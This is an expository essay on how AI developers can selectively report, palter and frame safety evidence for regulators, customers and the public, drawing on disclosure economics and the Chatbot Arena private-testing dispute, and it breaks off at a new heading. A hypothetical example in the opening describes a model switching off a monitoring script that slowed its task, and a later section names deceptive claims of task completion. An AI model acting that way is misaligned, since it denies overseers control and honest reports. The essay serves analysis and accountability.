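# Strategic framing of safety evidence for regulators, customers and the public

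## The evidence, the audiences and the kinds of report

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour, then report the results separately to regulators, business customers, investors, outside specialists who check the company's work, and the public. Strategic framing of safety evidence means shaping those reports so that each group believes what suits the company. A company can do this without saying anything false, by choosing which tests to run, which results to pass on, how to interpret them and who hears which version. Economists have modelled this kind of communication since the early 1980s, and accounting researchers have studied it in company reports, so much of the theory and evidence is older than the AI industry.

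A developer might have twenty safety results for a new model, of which fourteen look good. Three of the bad ones show the model leaking confidential files when an attacker hides instructions in a document. Two show it helping too much with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The last shows that the model, while used in the developer's own offices, switched off a monitoring script that was slowing down its task. The developer's *evidence base* is these results plus everything else it knows that bears on safety, including tests it ran and never reported. The developer must use this evidence to write to a regulator, its business customers and the public.

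### Who decides what, and from which document

An *audience* here is a group that receives a report and makes its own decision. Besides regulators, customers and the public, this includes investors and outside evaluators.

| Audience | What it decides | The error that costs it most | What it mainly reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether to permit a release or demand more safeguards | Letting through a model that does serious harm | Confidential filings, risk reports |
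| Business customers | Whether to build on the model, and for which tasks | Relying on a model that fails in their own use | Marketing, system cards |
| The public | Whether to use the product, protest, or back regulation | Staying calm about a real danger | Marketing, press accounts of the published reports |
| Investors | Whether to buy shares, and at what price | Overpaying for a company with a hidden liability | The prospectus |
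| Outside evaluators | Whether to endorse the developer's conclusions, and what to probe next | Vouching for a claim that later proves false | Full or lightly redacted risk reports |

The same result can matter a great deal to one audience and hardly at all to another. An insurer that wants the model to read claims files cares about the three leaks but little about the chemistry. The regulator may have the opposite priorities. An individual member of the public loses little by overestimating or underestimating the risk, and so has little reason to read a long technical document. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also includes rival developers, who can tighten their own safeguards when they learn of a new danger.

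A *system card* is what a developer publishes with a model, giving its test results and safeguards. A *risk report* appears periodically and argues how much risk the developer's models pose. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes one every three to six months. At least 200 employees receive the full text, while the public receives a version with *redactions*, or passages removed. Confidential filings go to a government office. For example, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A prospectus describes what could go wrong with an investment for prospective shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) directs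 readers to consider its risk factors before buying shares. Marketing covers launch posts, product pages and sales presentations.

A *private report*, such as a confidential filing, reaches only one audience. A *public report*, such as a system card, reaches every audience, and each audience knows that the others have it too. This shared knowledge matters because a developer words its claims differently when it knows that its regulator and its customers will read the same sentence.

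### How a report changes a belief

In the models, a belief is a probability. An audience's *prior* is the probability it gives to a claim before receiving a report, and its *posterior* is the probability it gives afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two.

Suppose a customer gives a 60% chance to the claim that the model is safe enough to use. The developer reports that the model passed a test. Safe models pass this test 90% of the time and unsafe ones 30% of the time. Out of 100 such models, 60 would be safe and 54 of those would pass; 40 would be unsafe and 12 of those would pass. That makes 66 passes, of which 54 come from safe models:

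posterior = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82

A failed test would have taken the customer down to 6 in 34, or about 18%.

Whether 82% is enough depends on how harmful each of the two possible errors would be. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) represents this with a single number, q. A receiver loses q by acting on a false claim and 1 − q by refusing to act on a true one. If p is the posterior probability that the claim is true, the expected loss is q(1 − p) from acting and (1 − q)p from refusing. Acting has the smaller expected loss exactly when p is greater than q, so q is the level of belief at which the receiver changes its decision.

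If wrongly trusting the model is three times as bad for the customer as wrongly rejecting it, q is 0.75 and the customer buys. A regulator who thinks a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal has a q of 0.9, and so refuses approval given the same report and the same prior. A second, independent pass would bring the posterior to about 93% and satisfy both. The developer already has a motive to write two different reports, even though nobody has misled anybody, because its regulator needs more persuading than its customer.

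The calculation also depends on whether the developer would have reported a failure as readily as a pass, which the customer may not know. The figures of 90% and 30% are right only if it would have. If it would instead have hidden a failure and run another test, a reported pass is weaker evidence, and a reader who takes it at face value ends up with too high a posterior.

### How far a reader can rely on a statement

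Game theorists have worked out what readers should believe under three assumptions about the sender, and each model in later sections is based on one of them.

*Cheap talk* consists of statements that anyone can make without effort or expense and that nobody can check, such as "We take safety extremely seriously." A developer that always wants to look safer would say this whatever its twenty results were, so a careful reader learns nothing from it. Under *verifiable disclosure*, the sender can withhold results but cannot falsify them, as when an outside evaluator can rerun any test that the developer reports. Silence is then informative, because a developer with good results would have reason to report them. *Commitment* means that the developer binds itself to a testing and reporting rule before it knows the results. The best-known model with commitment is *Bayesian persuasion*, in which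 the sender picks the rule that best serves its own interests, and the receivers, who know the rule, update correctly on what they see.

Fréchette and colleagues modelled cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and Bayesian persuasion as versions of one game. The sender announces a reporting rule, then learns the truth and may secretly revise the rule. The announced rule produces the message with probability ρ, and otherwise the revised one does. Setting ρ to zero gives cheap talk if the sender can lie, and verifiable disclosure if it can withhold the truth but not lie. Setting ρ to one gives Bayesian persuasion. The theory predicts that more commitment increases the information conveyed when senders can lie, because receivers have more reason to believe them, but reduces it when senders can only withhold. This is because a sender that has committed to disclosing some of the bad cases can make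 its silence reassuring in the rest.

In the laboratory, Fréchette and colleagues found that people moved in both directions the theory predicted. The theory also predicts that under full commitment it makes no difference whether senders can lie. But receivers learned more when senders could not lie, apparently because some senders never worked out how to exploit their commitment. This is some reason to want checkable reports even from a developer that has bound itself to a testing plan.

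Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies communication that falls between cheap talk, where lying has no direct drawback for the sender, and verifiable disclosure, where lying is impossible. Real communication is seldom at either extreme. A sender can lie but may face a penalty if an audit catches it, have to work to falsify the figures, or simply dislike lying. Nearly every sender then exaggerates somewhat, and readers discount the claims. A sender who told the exact truth would look worse than it is, because readers would discount its figures too. An unusually candid safety report could suffer in the same way when compared with competitors' reports.

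One document can mix statements from across this scale. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but they can hardly confirm what a developer reports about the models it uses internally, as Charnock and colleagues concede about their own proposals for such reporting. In the example, the leaks are close to the verifiable end, and the incident with the monitoring script is close to cheap talk until an outsider gets access to the logs.

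### Lying, paltering and tailoring

Suppose the model interfered with monitoring in the spring, and the regulator later asks whether it has ever done so. "No" would be a lie. "Our monitoring has run without interruption for the past ninety days" could be true, but would leave the regulator with the same false belief. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call this *paltering*, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It differs from omission because the speaker sets out to change what the listener believes, rather than only leaving a mistake uncorrected.

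Their most direct evidence comes from a face-to-face negotiation. Eighty students each played the owner of land worth far more for commercial use than for housing. The buyers, whom the researchers had trained, all planned commercial development. Each student asked the buyer about these plans and heard the truth, a lie, or a palter such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

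| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the buyer planned commercial use | Lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty (1–7), after sellers learned the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.46 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million | 2.32 |

The palter did almost as much damage as the lie, and the differences between those two rows are not statistically significant. Each group had fewer than thirty people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but the gap between either row and the truth row is very large.

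People also seem more comfortable paltering than lying. In an online experiment, Rogers and colleagues asked 550 participants to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start. Telling the truth gave them a 30% chance of a one-dollar bonus. Some participants could lie instead, which raised the chance to 80%, and 55% of them did. Others could palter, which raised it to only 60%, yet 71% of them did.

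An often-quoted figure from the same paper deserves more caution. In a survey of 184 executives, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said they lied outright. Harvard Business School found in 2023 that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, had committed research misconduct in other work, a finding Gino disputes. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where the paper's authors record who handled its data, three of Gino's four co-authors state that Gino helped collect the data for this survey but not for the other studies. The two experiments are better evidence in any case, because they observed choices and beliefs rather than asking people about their habits.

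Reports to different audiences can differ for good reasons. A developer that sends an insurance client ten pages on data leaks and omits the evidence on chemistry is tailoring the report to its reader, who probably appreciates it. A workable test for a suspect difference is whether the audience would decide differently if it saw what the others were shown.

We can apply this test to the earlier numbers. The customer read about one pass, reached 82% and bought. Suppose the regulator's version also included a second test of the same quality, which the model failed. A customer who saw both results would be at about 39%, far below the 75% needed to buy, so the customer's report was misleading even though every sentence in it was true. The insurer's report passes because the insurer would still have bought after seeing the omitted chemistry results.

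Anthropic's policy contains a similar test. It counts a risk report as "significantly redacted" if the cuts remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions. Anthropic's test concerns an expert's ability to assess an argument, while the test here concerns a particular audience's decision. An expert might consider an omission unimportant even though the missing information would have changed a hospital's decision.

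Some cases are hard to judge. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but leaves out its risks to everybody else, such as workers losing skills they hand over to a machine. One could answer that a prospectus is written for shareholders. Chakravorti replies that these wider harms may eventually affect shareholders too. If that is right, the omission could bear on their decision as well.

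The test has two weaknesses. Someone has to see all the versions to apply it. It also compares reports only with one another, so it misses any result that the developer withheld from every audience.

### Good reasons for different versions

Anthropic gives four reasons for redacting a public risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also allows the company to redact or summarise public results to protect intellectual property or safety.

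The strongest reason is safety. A full account of the two chemistry results could serve as a recipe, and a description of exactly how a monitor works helps anyone trying to get past it, possibly including a misaligned model. Charnock and colleagues usefully distinguish training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which a developer can usually describe without exposing a weakness, from the specific filters and monitors that catch violations, which it often cannot. The next reason is trade secrets. Competitors would learn a good deal about a company's plans from how it divides its computing power between research and customers, and might speed up in response. The last reason is that readers have different needs, as with the insurer.

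These reasons usually justify withholding a method, but much less often a conclusion. The public does not need to know which prompt defeats a safeguard, but disclosing that the safeguard fails one time in fifty would not help an attacker much. Kolt and colleagues make a similar division in their reporting scheme. Only governments receive details of architecture, training and computing power, while governments, other developers and independent experts all receive information about risk assessments, incidents and safeguards. They admit that the two categories overlap, since a new alignment technique can be both a safety measure and a commercial asset.

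Reputation, which both papers list among developers' concerns, is an awkward reason for withholding results, because a developer that hides a bad result for fear of losing customers does so precisely because they would decide differently if they knew. There is still an argument for some confidentiality. A company that must publish every unflattering finding may stop looking for them, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that confidential reviews make developers more open with reviewers. These are reasons to give the regulator or an evaluator a fuller private report, even though customers and the public are worse off for not seeing it. They do not justify telling customers and the public that the missing results were good.

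## Leaving results out

A developer can hide a bad result from its customers without claiming that the result was good, because they may never wonder about it. According to a well-known argument in economics, hiding the result should fail because sensible readers will take silence as bad news. But the argument holds only under several conditions, and AI developers seldom report under all of them.

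### Why silence should give a developer away

Suppose every developer runs the same safety test. Scores range from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest), and every score is equally likely. Under verifiable disclosure, a developer can withhold its score from an audience but not falsify it. Each developer wants to look as safe as possible.

If every developer said nothing, the audience would expect each of them to have the average score, 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 would therefore do better to show its result. Once they have done so, the hidden scores lie between 0 and 0.5 and average 0.25. A developer with 0.4 now looks worse than it is, so it shows its score too, as does everyone else above 0.25. The hidden scores then average 0.125, and this repeats until the audience takes silence to mean a score of 0. In this process, called *unravelling*, the audience treats silence as bad news, so all but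 the worst-placed developers disclose.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both made the argument in 1981, and Hotz and Xiao say they did so independently. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes a salesman facing a buyer, and suggests that the same kind of model fits a regulated firm facing its regulator. The salesman can be as vague as he likes, provided that what he says is true. For example, he can claim that a product "meets or exceeds" some standard.

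A developer cannot make itself look safer than it is by being vague if its audience understands the developers' strategy and updates correctly. A developer can always show everything, so it never settles for a report that makes it look less safe than it is. The audience's estimates are also right on average, so one developer could look safer than it is only if another looked less safe than it is, and no developer would accept that.

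Milgrom points out that this takes the idea of checkable reports to an extreme, because the buyer must be able to verify each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." Rerunning a developer's published tests does not show that the developer reported every result.

### When disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose that showing a result costs a developer 0.1, measured on the same scale as the scores, because it reveals something useful to competitors. Let x be the score at which a developer is indifferent between showing its result and staying silent. Showing it is worth x − 0.1, and staying silent is worth x/2, the average of the scores below x. These are equal when x is 0.2, so developers scoring below 0.2 stay silent and the audience treats silence as a score of 0.1. In general, the cut-off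 is twice the cost.

The loss from disclosing a result can differ by audience. A confidential filing reveals less than a published report, so suppose the loss is 0.02 for filing and 0.15 for publishing. Developers then file any score above 0.04 but publish only scores above 0.3. A developer with a score of 0.2 therefore tells only the regulator. The public assumes that a silent developer has a score of 0.15, so it slightly underestimates this one and overestimates one with a score of 0.1. These errors cancel out across all the silent developers, so this kind of secrecy does not mislead the public on average.

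That changes if the public is wrong about the cost. Suppose developers convince the public that publishing costs 0.25 when the true figure is still 0.15. The public then expects every developer scoring below 0.5 to stay silent, and assumes that silent developers average 0.25. Developers respond by hiding every score below 0.4, and these average only 0.2, which is lower than the public assumes. Developers therefore have a reason to exaggerate how dangerous or commercially damaging publishing would be, even though some of their worries may be real.

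### When nobody knows whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers with no trade secret to protect withhold information that would move their share price without affecting future earnings, such as an earnings forecast. Dye's explanation is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who has none. Similarly, an AI developer that never tested whether its model interferes with monitoring cannot easily prove that it has no results to hide.

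To put numbers on this, let p be the probability that a result exists. Safety is still uniform between 0 and 1, a result reveals it exactly, and disclosure is free again. Developers withhold results below some cut-off x. The silent developers are then a mixture. A share 1 − p have no result, and their safety averages 1/2. A share px have a result below x, and theirs averages x/2. The average over both is

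meaning of silence = [(1 − p)/2 + px²/2] / [(1 − p) + px]

A developer whose result is exactly x must do equally well by showing it or hiding it, so this average must itself equal x. Rearranging gives px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0, and the solution is

x = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If 75% of developers have a result (p = 0.75), those who score below 1/3 (x) stay silent. Out of 100 developers, 25 have no result and would average 1/2 if tested. Another 25 have a result below 1/3 and average 1/6. Together, the 50 silent developers average 1/3, which matches x. The audience can't tell the two groups apart, so it marks the developers without a result down from 1/2 to 1/3. Even when p is 0.99, the small doubt about whether a developer has a result lets developers hide the lowest 9% of their scores.

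Suppose a developer reports separately to the public and to a regulator. The public believes that p is 0.75. The regulator has seen the developer's testing schedule in a confidential filing and believes that p is 0.96, which gives a cut-off of 1/6. If the developer's score is 0.25, it shows the regulator but not the public. If its score is 0.1, it shows neither, and the public expects a score of 1/3 while the regulator expects 1/6. If both would object to any model they expected to score below 0.25, the regulator would then object and the public would not, even though neither had been shown a score.

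Suppose too that the regulator's value for p is correct. Of 100 developers, 4 would have no result and 32 would be hiding a score below 1/3 from the public. These 36 average about 0.2, so the public's estimate of 1/3 is much too high. Each reader infers sensibly from what it knows, but the public does not know how much testing was done.

Knowing that a test took place would help the public, even without knowing the result. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* studies investors who each have some chance of finding out whether a firm has received information. The higher that chance, the worse the information must be before the firm withholds it. Advance registration, which drug regulators adopted after companies left unfavourable trials unpublished, works partly by raising the chance that outsiders know a trial took place.

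### The best of many runs

A developer can run a safety test several times, varying choices such as the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the version of the model, and then report only one result, so knowing that a test took place is not enough.

Suppose each run independently gives a random score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. The chance that all n runs score below some level m is mⁿ, so the best of n runs averages n/(n + 1). One run averages 0.5, the best of three averages 0.75, and the best of nine averages 0.9. Each reported score is genuine, and an outsider who asked for the records of the reported run would find nothing wrong.

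A reader who knows n can correct for the selection. If the best score is m, the others are equally likely to be anywhere below m, so all n runs average m(n + 1)/(2n). For a best score of 0.9 out of nine runs, that is 0.5. A reader who assumes there was only one run would take the average to be 0.9. Milgrom's paper includes a version in which the buyer has time to take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. The buyer avoids being fooled only because he knows how many facts there were. Milgrom mentions the case where that number can't be verified but doesn't explore it.

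Picking the best result is not always misleading, because if the runs are of different versions of a model and the developer releases the version that scored highest, part of that version's lead may be real. When half the variation in scores comes from real differences and half from luck, the winner will keep roughly half of its lead over the average on a new test. A central question in a dispute over the best-known AI leaderboard was how much of such a lead is luck.

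### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, users see answers to their prompt from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. The ratings measure what users like, not whether a model is safe, but they provide an unusually well-documented case of developers choosing which private results to publish.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about two million of these comparisons. They also collected their own smaller sample between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate vision leaderboard. Google had tested 10, and they found none from academic laboratories. Developers saw the scores of their private variants and did not have to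 publish them.

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests many variants and keeps the best, to estimate how much this raises its score. The main text puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants, though a summary box in the same paper still gives about 100 points for 10. They also tried it on the real leaderboard, where two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

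Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard and was formerly called LMArena, disputed much of this. It said the simulated gain depended on how widely the researchers had chosen to spread the variants' scores. It estimated that a developer that ran 50 private tests would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would shrink to zero as new users voted. Any larger gain, it argued, would have to come from a better model, which a leaderboard is supposed to identify. Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

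Arena is right that the identical copies do not show a difference in performance. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But Singh and colleagues were arguing that a developer can benefit from this kind of luck by publishing the higher score. The larger disagreement, between Arena's 11 points and the simulation's 50, is partly about what to count. Arena's figure seems to cover luck alone, while the simulated variants also differed in quality, so 50 points is probably too high an estimate of how far luck can inflate a score.

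A score can also mislead when the variant that earned it is really different from the one people can use, as with Meta's Llama 4 entry on LMArena. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena then arranged to add the publicly downloadable version.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began marking a score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release. The mark stays until enough people have voted on the released model. This goes further than Arena's first proposal, which covered only developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also requires a developer that lists a model shortly before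 its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released models are identical.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. Arena's policy does neither. Developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before testing ends. New votes gradually correct a lucky score, but readers still can't see how many variants the developer tried or how badly the others did.

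Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models. Private testing is also closely tied to Arena's business, since the company now sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put its annualised revenue at $100 million eight months after that service began. This does not show that Arena favours its clients, but it does mean that Arena risks more revenue if it imposes limits they dislike. Private testing may soon affect safety rankings too. In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks models on failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. If developers can choose among private variants there as well, they can select for a good safety score.

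### Whether people treat silence as bad news

So far the readers have reasoned correctly from what they knew. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested in the laboratory whether people do. In their game, a sender privately sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more for high ones. By the unravelling argument, senders with a 5 or a 4 should show their numbers, then those with a 3, then those with a 2. A receiver who gets no number should therefore guess 1.

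Senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many receivers guessed too high because they were not suspicious enough when a sender showed no number. The senders seem to have understood this and hidden low numbers because it benefited them. Their expectations of what receivers would guess were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they hid.

These receivers had an easier job than most readers of a safety report, because they knew that the sender had a number and what the sender wanted. Their excess trust was mainly a problem without repeated feedback, which is scarce outside the laboratory. A customer who buys an AI product rarely finds out what the developer left out of the system card. A regulator that can inspect the files afterwards has a better chance to learn.

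A developer can get away with hiding poor results even if only some of its audience is trusting. Suppose again that scores run from 0 to 1, and that everyone knows a result exists. When the developer doesn't publish it, half the readers ignore the silence and assume the average score, 0.5. The other half correctly infer that the score was low enough to hide. A developer that cares about the average opinion will hide any score below 1/3, because its silence leads the trusting half to estimate 0.5 and the careful half 1/6, which average 1/3. Dye's example has the same cut-off when p is 0.75, but here readers are certain that the developer ran the test.

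A report's layout might make some difference to whether readers become suspicious of missing results. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, which builds on this experiment, cites several studies in which people handled a set of possible cases better when the presentation drew attention to each one. On that basis, a table with an empty row for an unreported test should prompt more suspicion than a report that never mentions the test.

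Requiring disclosure would not fully solve the problem, because senders can also hide a bad result in a complicated report. In *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), senders had to report their information truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose a complex report more than half the time and profited from it, because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading such reports.

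### When only some customers understand

Some readers would draw the right conclusion from a result if they could understand it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers* (Fishman and Hagerty, 2003) shows that sellers may not disclose even good news if too few customers can understand the disclosure.

Suppose an AI product is worth $100 to a customer if it is secure and $40 if it is not, and each is equally likely. Of 100 customers, 20 can understand a security report. The other 80 can see that a report exists but cannot tell whether its results are good or bad. Everyone pays the same price. Without a report, all 100 are willing to pay the average value of $70, and the seller takes in $7,000. A seller with a secure product could publish its results and charge $100, but only the 20 who understood them would buy, bringing in $2,000. If it published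 and kept the price at $70, it would sell no more. It therefore has no reason to publish, and customers learn nothing about the product's security from the lack of a report. Publishing and charging $100 would bring in more than $7,000 only if more than 70 of the 100 customers could understand the report.

Suppose the law requires the report. A seller with a secure product still sells to everyone at $70, and the 20 customers who understand the report know they are getting something worth $100. A seller with an insecure product loses those 20 and takes in $5,600 from the rest. The customers who don't understand the report still pay $70 for something worth $70 on average, while the seller takes in $700 less on average. Fishman and Hagerty reach the same general conclusion for markets like this, that a duty to disclose helps the customers who understand the disclosure, makes no difference to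 those who don't, and harms the seller.

They expect to find such duties where product information is hard to understand, as AI safety evidence is. A bank with its own security team would benefit from a mandatory report on data leaks, while a small shop might be no better off. The shop would benefit if an outside evaluator turned the report into a rating it could understand. The example leaves out people who never buy the product, such as the bank's account holders. They are safer if the bank reads the report and rejects an insecure model, even if they couldn't have understood the report themselves.

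## Supplying an interpretation with the results

Even a developer that publishes every result has to explain what the results mean. *Framing* is the choice of interpretation, comparison or wording that accompanies a given set of results. It can change what readers believe even when they all have the complete figures.

### From 30 successful attacks to 12

Suppose a developer attacks two versions of its model 1,000 times each by hiding instructions in documents. The old version leaks a file 30 times and the new one 12 times. If the attempts are independent, luck alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so the new version is probably better. The developer can describe the result in at least three ways, all true.

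| Wording | Question it answers | Decision it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| "Down 60%" | Is the new version better than the old one? | Upgrade, or credit the developer with progress |
| "1.2% succeed" | How often will an attack get through? | Use the model where attacks are rare |
| "12 working attacks" | Is there anything left to fix? | Delay the release or add safeguards |

A figure that answers one reader's question may not answer another's. A new customer deciding whether to use the model learns little from "down 60%", because a fall from 300 leaks to 120 is also 60%. An insurer that expects 200 malicious documents a year can calculate from "1.2% succeed" that two or three will cause a leak, and decide whether to accept that risk. A developer that wants the sale may still prefer to report the 60% reduction.

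The 60% also depends on using the old version as the baseline. If a version with no safeguards leaked 400 times, the developer could say that its safeguards stop 97% of successful attacks. If a competitor's model leaked 8 times, the competitor could say that the developer's model leaks 50% more often. Similarly, the model passes if the limit is 2% and fails if it is 1%, so a developer that sets the limit after seeing the result can always pass.

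The denominator matters at least as much. The 1.2% is a rate per attempt, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1.2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 95% for the old version. Measured per attacker, the success rate fell by about a quarter, rather than 60%. Or suppose the 1,000 attempts consisted of 50 techniques, each tried 20 times. If the 12 successes came from 12 different techniques, 24% of the techniques worked at least once.

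### How readers choose between explanations

A developer can go further than describing a change and explain why it happened, which also tells readers what to expect next. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, analyse this kind of persuasion. A receiver already has the data and an interpretation of them, then hears another interpretation from someone with an interest in the outcome. The receiver adopts the new one if it makes the known data at least as probable as the old one did:

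Pr(data | proposed interpretation) ≥ Pr(data | own interpretation)

The receiver then updates by Bayes' rule as though the adopted interpretation were correct.

Suppose a developer records 6, 6, 2 and 2 security incidents in the four quarters of a year. A customer assumes that the average rate was 4 per quarter throughout and that the variation was due to chance. The developer says that new safeguards, introduced halfway through the year, cut the rate from 6 to 2. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of λ per quarter, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of k incidents in a quarter as e^(−λ)λ^k/k!.

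| Incidents in the quarter | Probability if the rate is always 4 | Probability if the rate falls from 6 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.4% | 16.1% |
| 6 | 10.4% | 16.1% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 27.1% |
| All four together | 0.023% | 0.189% |

The developer's explanation makes the data (6/4)¹² × (2/4)⁴ ≈ 8.1 times as probable, so the customer adopts it. The customer now expects 2 incidents next quarter instead of 4, although the developer has supplied no new figures.

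### Why a good fit proves so little

The developer's explanation fits well partly because the developer chose it after seeing the counts. Suppose the rate never changed and 16 incidents fell at random across the four quarters. About 6% of the time, a developer free to pick any date and any two rates could still find an explanation in which the rate fell and which fitted at least 8.1 times better than a constant rate. If the developer tracked ten kinds of incident with similar totals, it would have a nearly even chance of finding at least one such explanation.

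A careful reader can correct for this freedom by averaging over all the rates and dates the developer might have chosen, instead of using only the best ones. If every rate from 0 to 10 is equally likely beforehand, and the change could have come after any of the first three quarters, the advantage of "the rate changed" over "the rate stayed the same" drops from 8.1 to about 1.8, so the counts still favour a change, but only slightly. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers don't make this correction, and point out that even social scientists find it hard to appreciate the danger of testing many hypotheses on the same data.

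The counts also don't show what caused a change. The calculation only compares rates and doesn't include safeguards. The rate could have fallen from 6 to 2 because customers cut their use of the model by two-thirds in the middle of the year, or because the developer adopted a narrower definition of an incident, and either explanation would fit the counts exactly as well. Usage figures would help separate these possibilities. New data would help too, since the developer could not have fitted its story to them. Five incidents in the next quarter would be about four times as likely at a rate of 4 as at a rate of 2, which would reduce the 8.1 to 1.9.

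### Audiences with different starting points

A persuader can't make a receiver believe just anything. If the receiver thinks something is rare, and the persuader says that the data are a sure sign of it, the persuader is also implying that such data are rare. The receiver may then prefer an explanation that makes the data less surprising. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that, however inventive the persuader, the receiver's posterior can't go above

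prior / Pr(data | own interpretation)

They illustrate this with two investors, but the same numbers also apply to a regulator and a customer who see the same good test result. Suppose each will approve or buy if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the safeguards are strong.

The regulator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the safeguards are strong. It thinks strong safeguards would produce this result 75% of the time and weak ones 25%, which makes the result 35% likely overall. Under this interpretation, the result raises the regulator's belief that the safeguards are strong to 43%. The developer can raise it to at most 0.20/0.35, or 57%, by claiming that strong safeguards always produce this result and weak ones do so only about 19% of the time.

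The customer is initially 40% confident that the safeguards are strong, and thinks the test is uninformative because it would give this result 64% of the time whether they were strong or weak. The developer can raise that confidence to 0.40/0.64, or about 63%, by saying that strong safeguards always produce the result and weak ones produce it 40% of the time.

The developer can persuade both the regulator and the customer with two private reports, but not with one public report. The customer would reject the version written for the regulator, because it makes the result only 51% likely from the customer's starting point. The regulator would accept the version written for the customer, but would end up at only 38%. Publishing both versions doesn't help, because the regulator would adopt the customer's version, which fits better. A public report could even backfire, because a regulator that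 started at 25% would have approved on its own reading, but would be at 45% after adopting the customer's version and would refuse.

So having to use one public report can restrain a developer, but only if its audiences differ enough. When they share a prior or an initial interpretation, one message can persuade them all. The limit is also loosest for audiences who find the data puzzling. If the regulator had thought the result only 20% likely, the developer could have made the regulator certain that the safeguards were strong. More data may not restrain the developer either. It does when the results have only one plausible reading, but ambiguous results give the developer more to interpret. Hundreds of pages of ambiguous transcripts could therefore leave readers more dependent on the developer's commentary than a short table of clear failures would.

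A persuader can also offer interpretations before anyone knows the result. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina (2024) studies a persuader who offers several, so that receivers can later adopt whichever fits the result best. In one example, a politician's supporters hear both that vote counts are 99% accurate and that the election will be rigged against him. Under the second account, he would be declared the winner only 1% of the time if he truly won, and half the time if he truly lost.

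Voters who start out 70% confident that the candidate will truly win trust the count if he is declared the winner and believe it was rigged if he is not. Their confidence that he truly won rises either way, to over 99% after a declared win and about 82% after a declared loss. Voters who start at 30%, below the dividing line of 33%, do the opposite, and their confidence falls either way. A developer could try the same thing before an outside evaluation by praising the evaluators' expertise while suggesting that their test often fails good models. People who already trusted the developer would trust it more after either result, and sceptics would trust it less.

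Aina finds that, with two possible truths and two possible results, receivers with no interpretation of their own are easiest to manipulate when their prior is close to 50%. Already having an interpretation that fits the results well gives receivers some protection. The real-world evidence is weaker. Polls showed that the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' confidence in an accurate count of their votes grew from about 11 percentage points before the 2020 US presidential election to about 52 points afterwards. The theory would predict this, but voters on the losing side often become less confident in elections, and wishful thinking could explain some of the change.

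### When a rival interpreter helps

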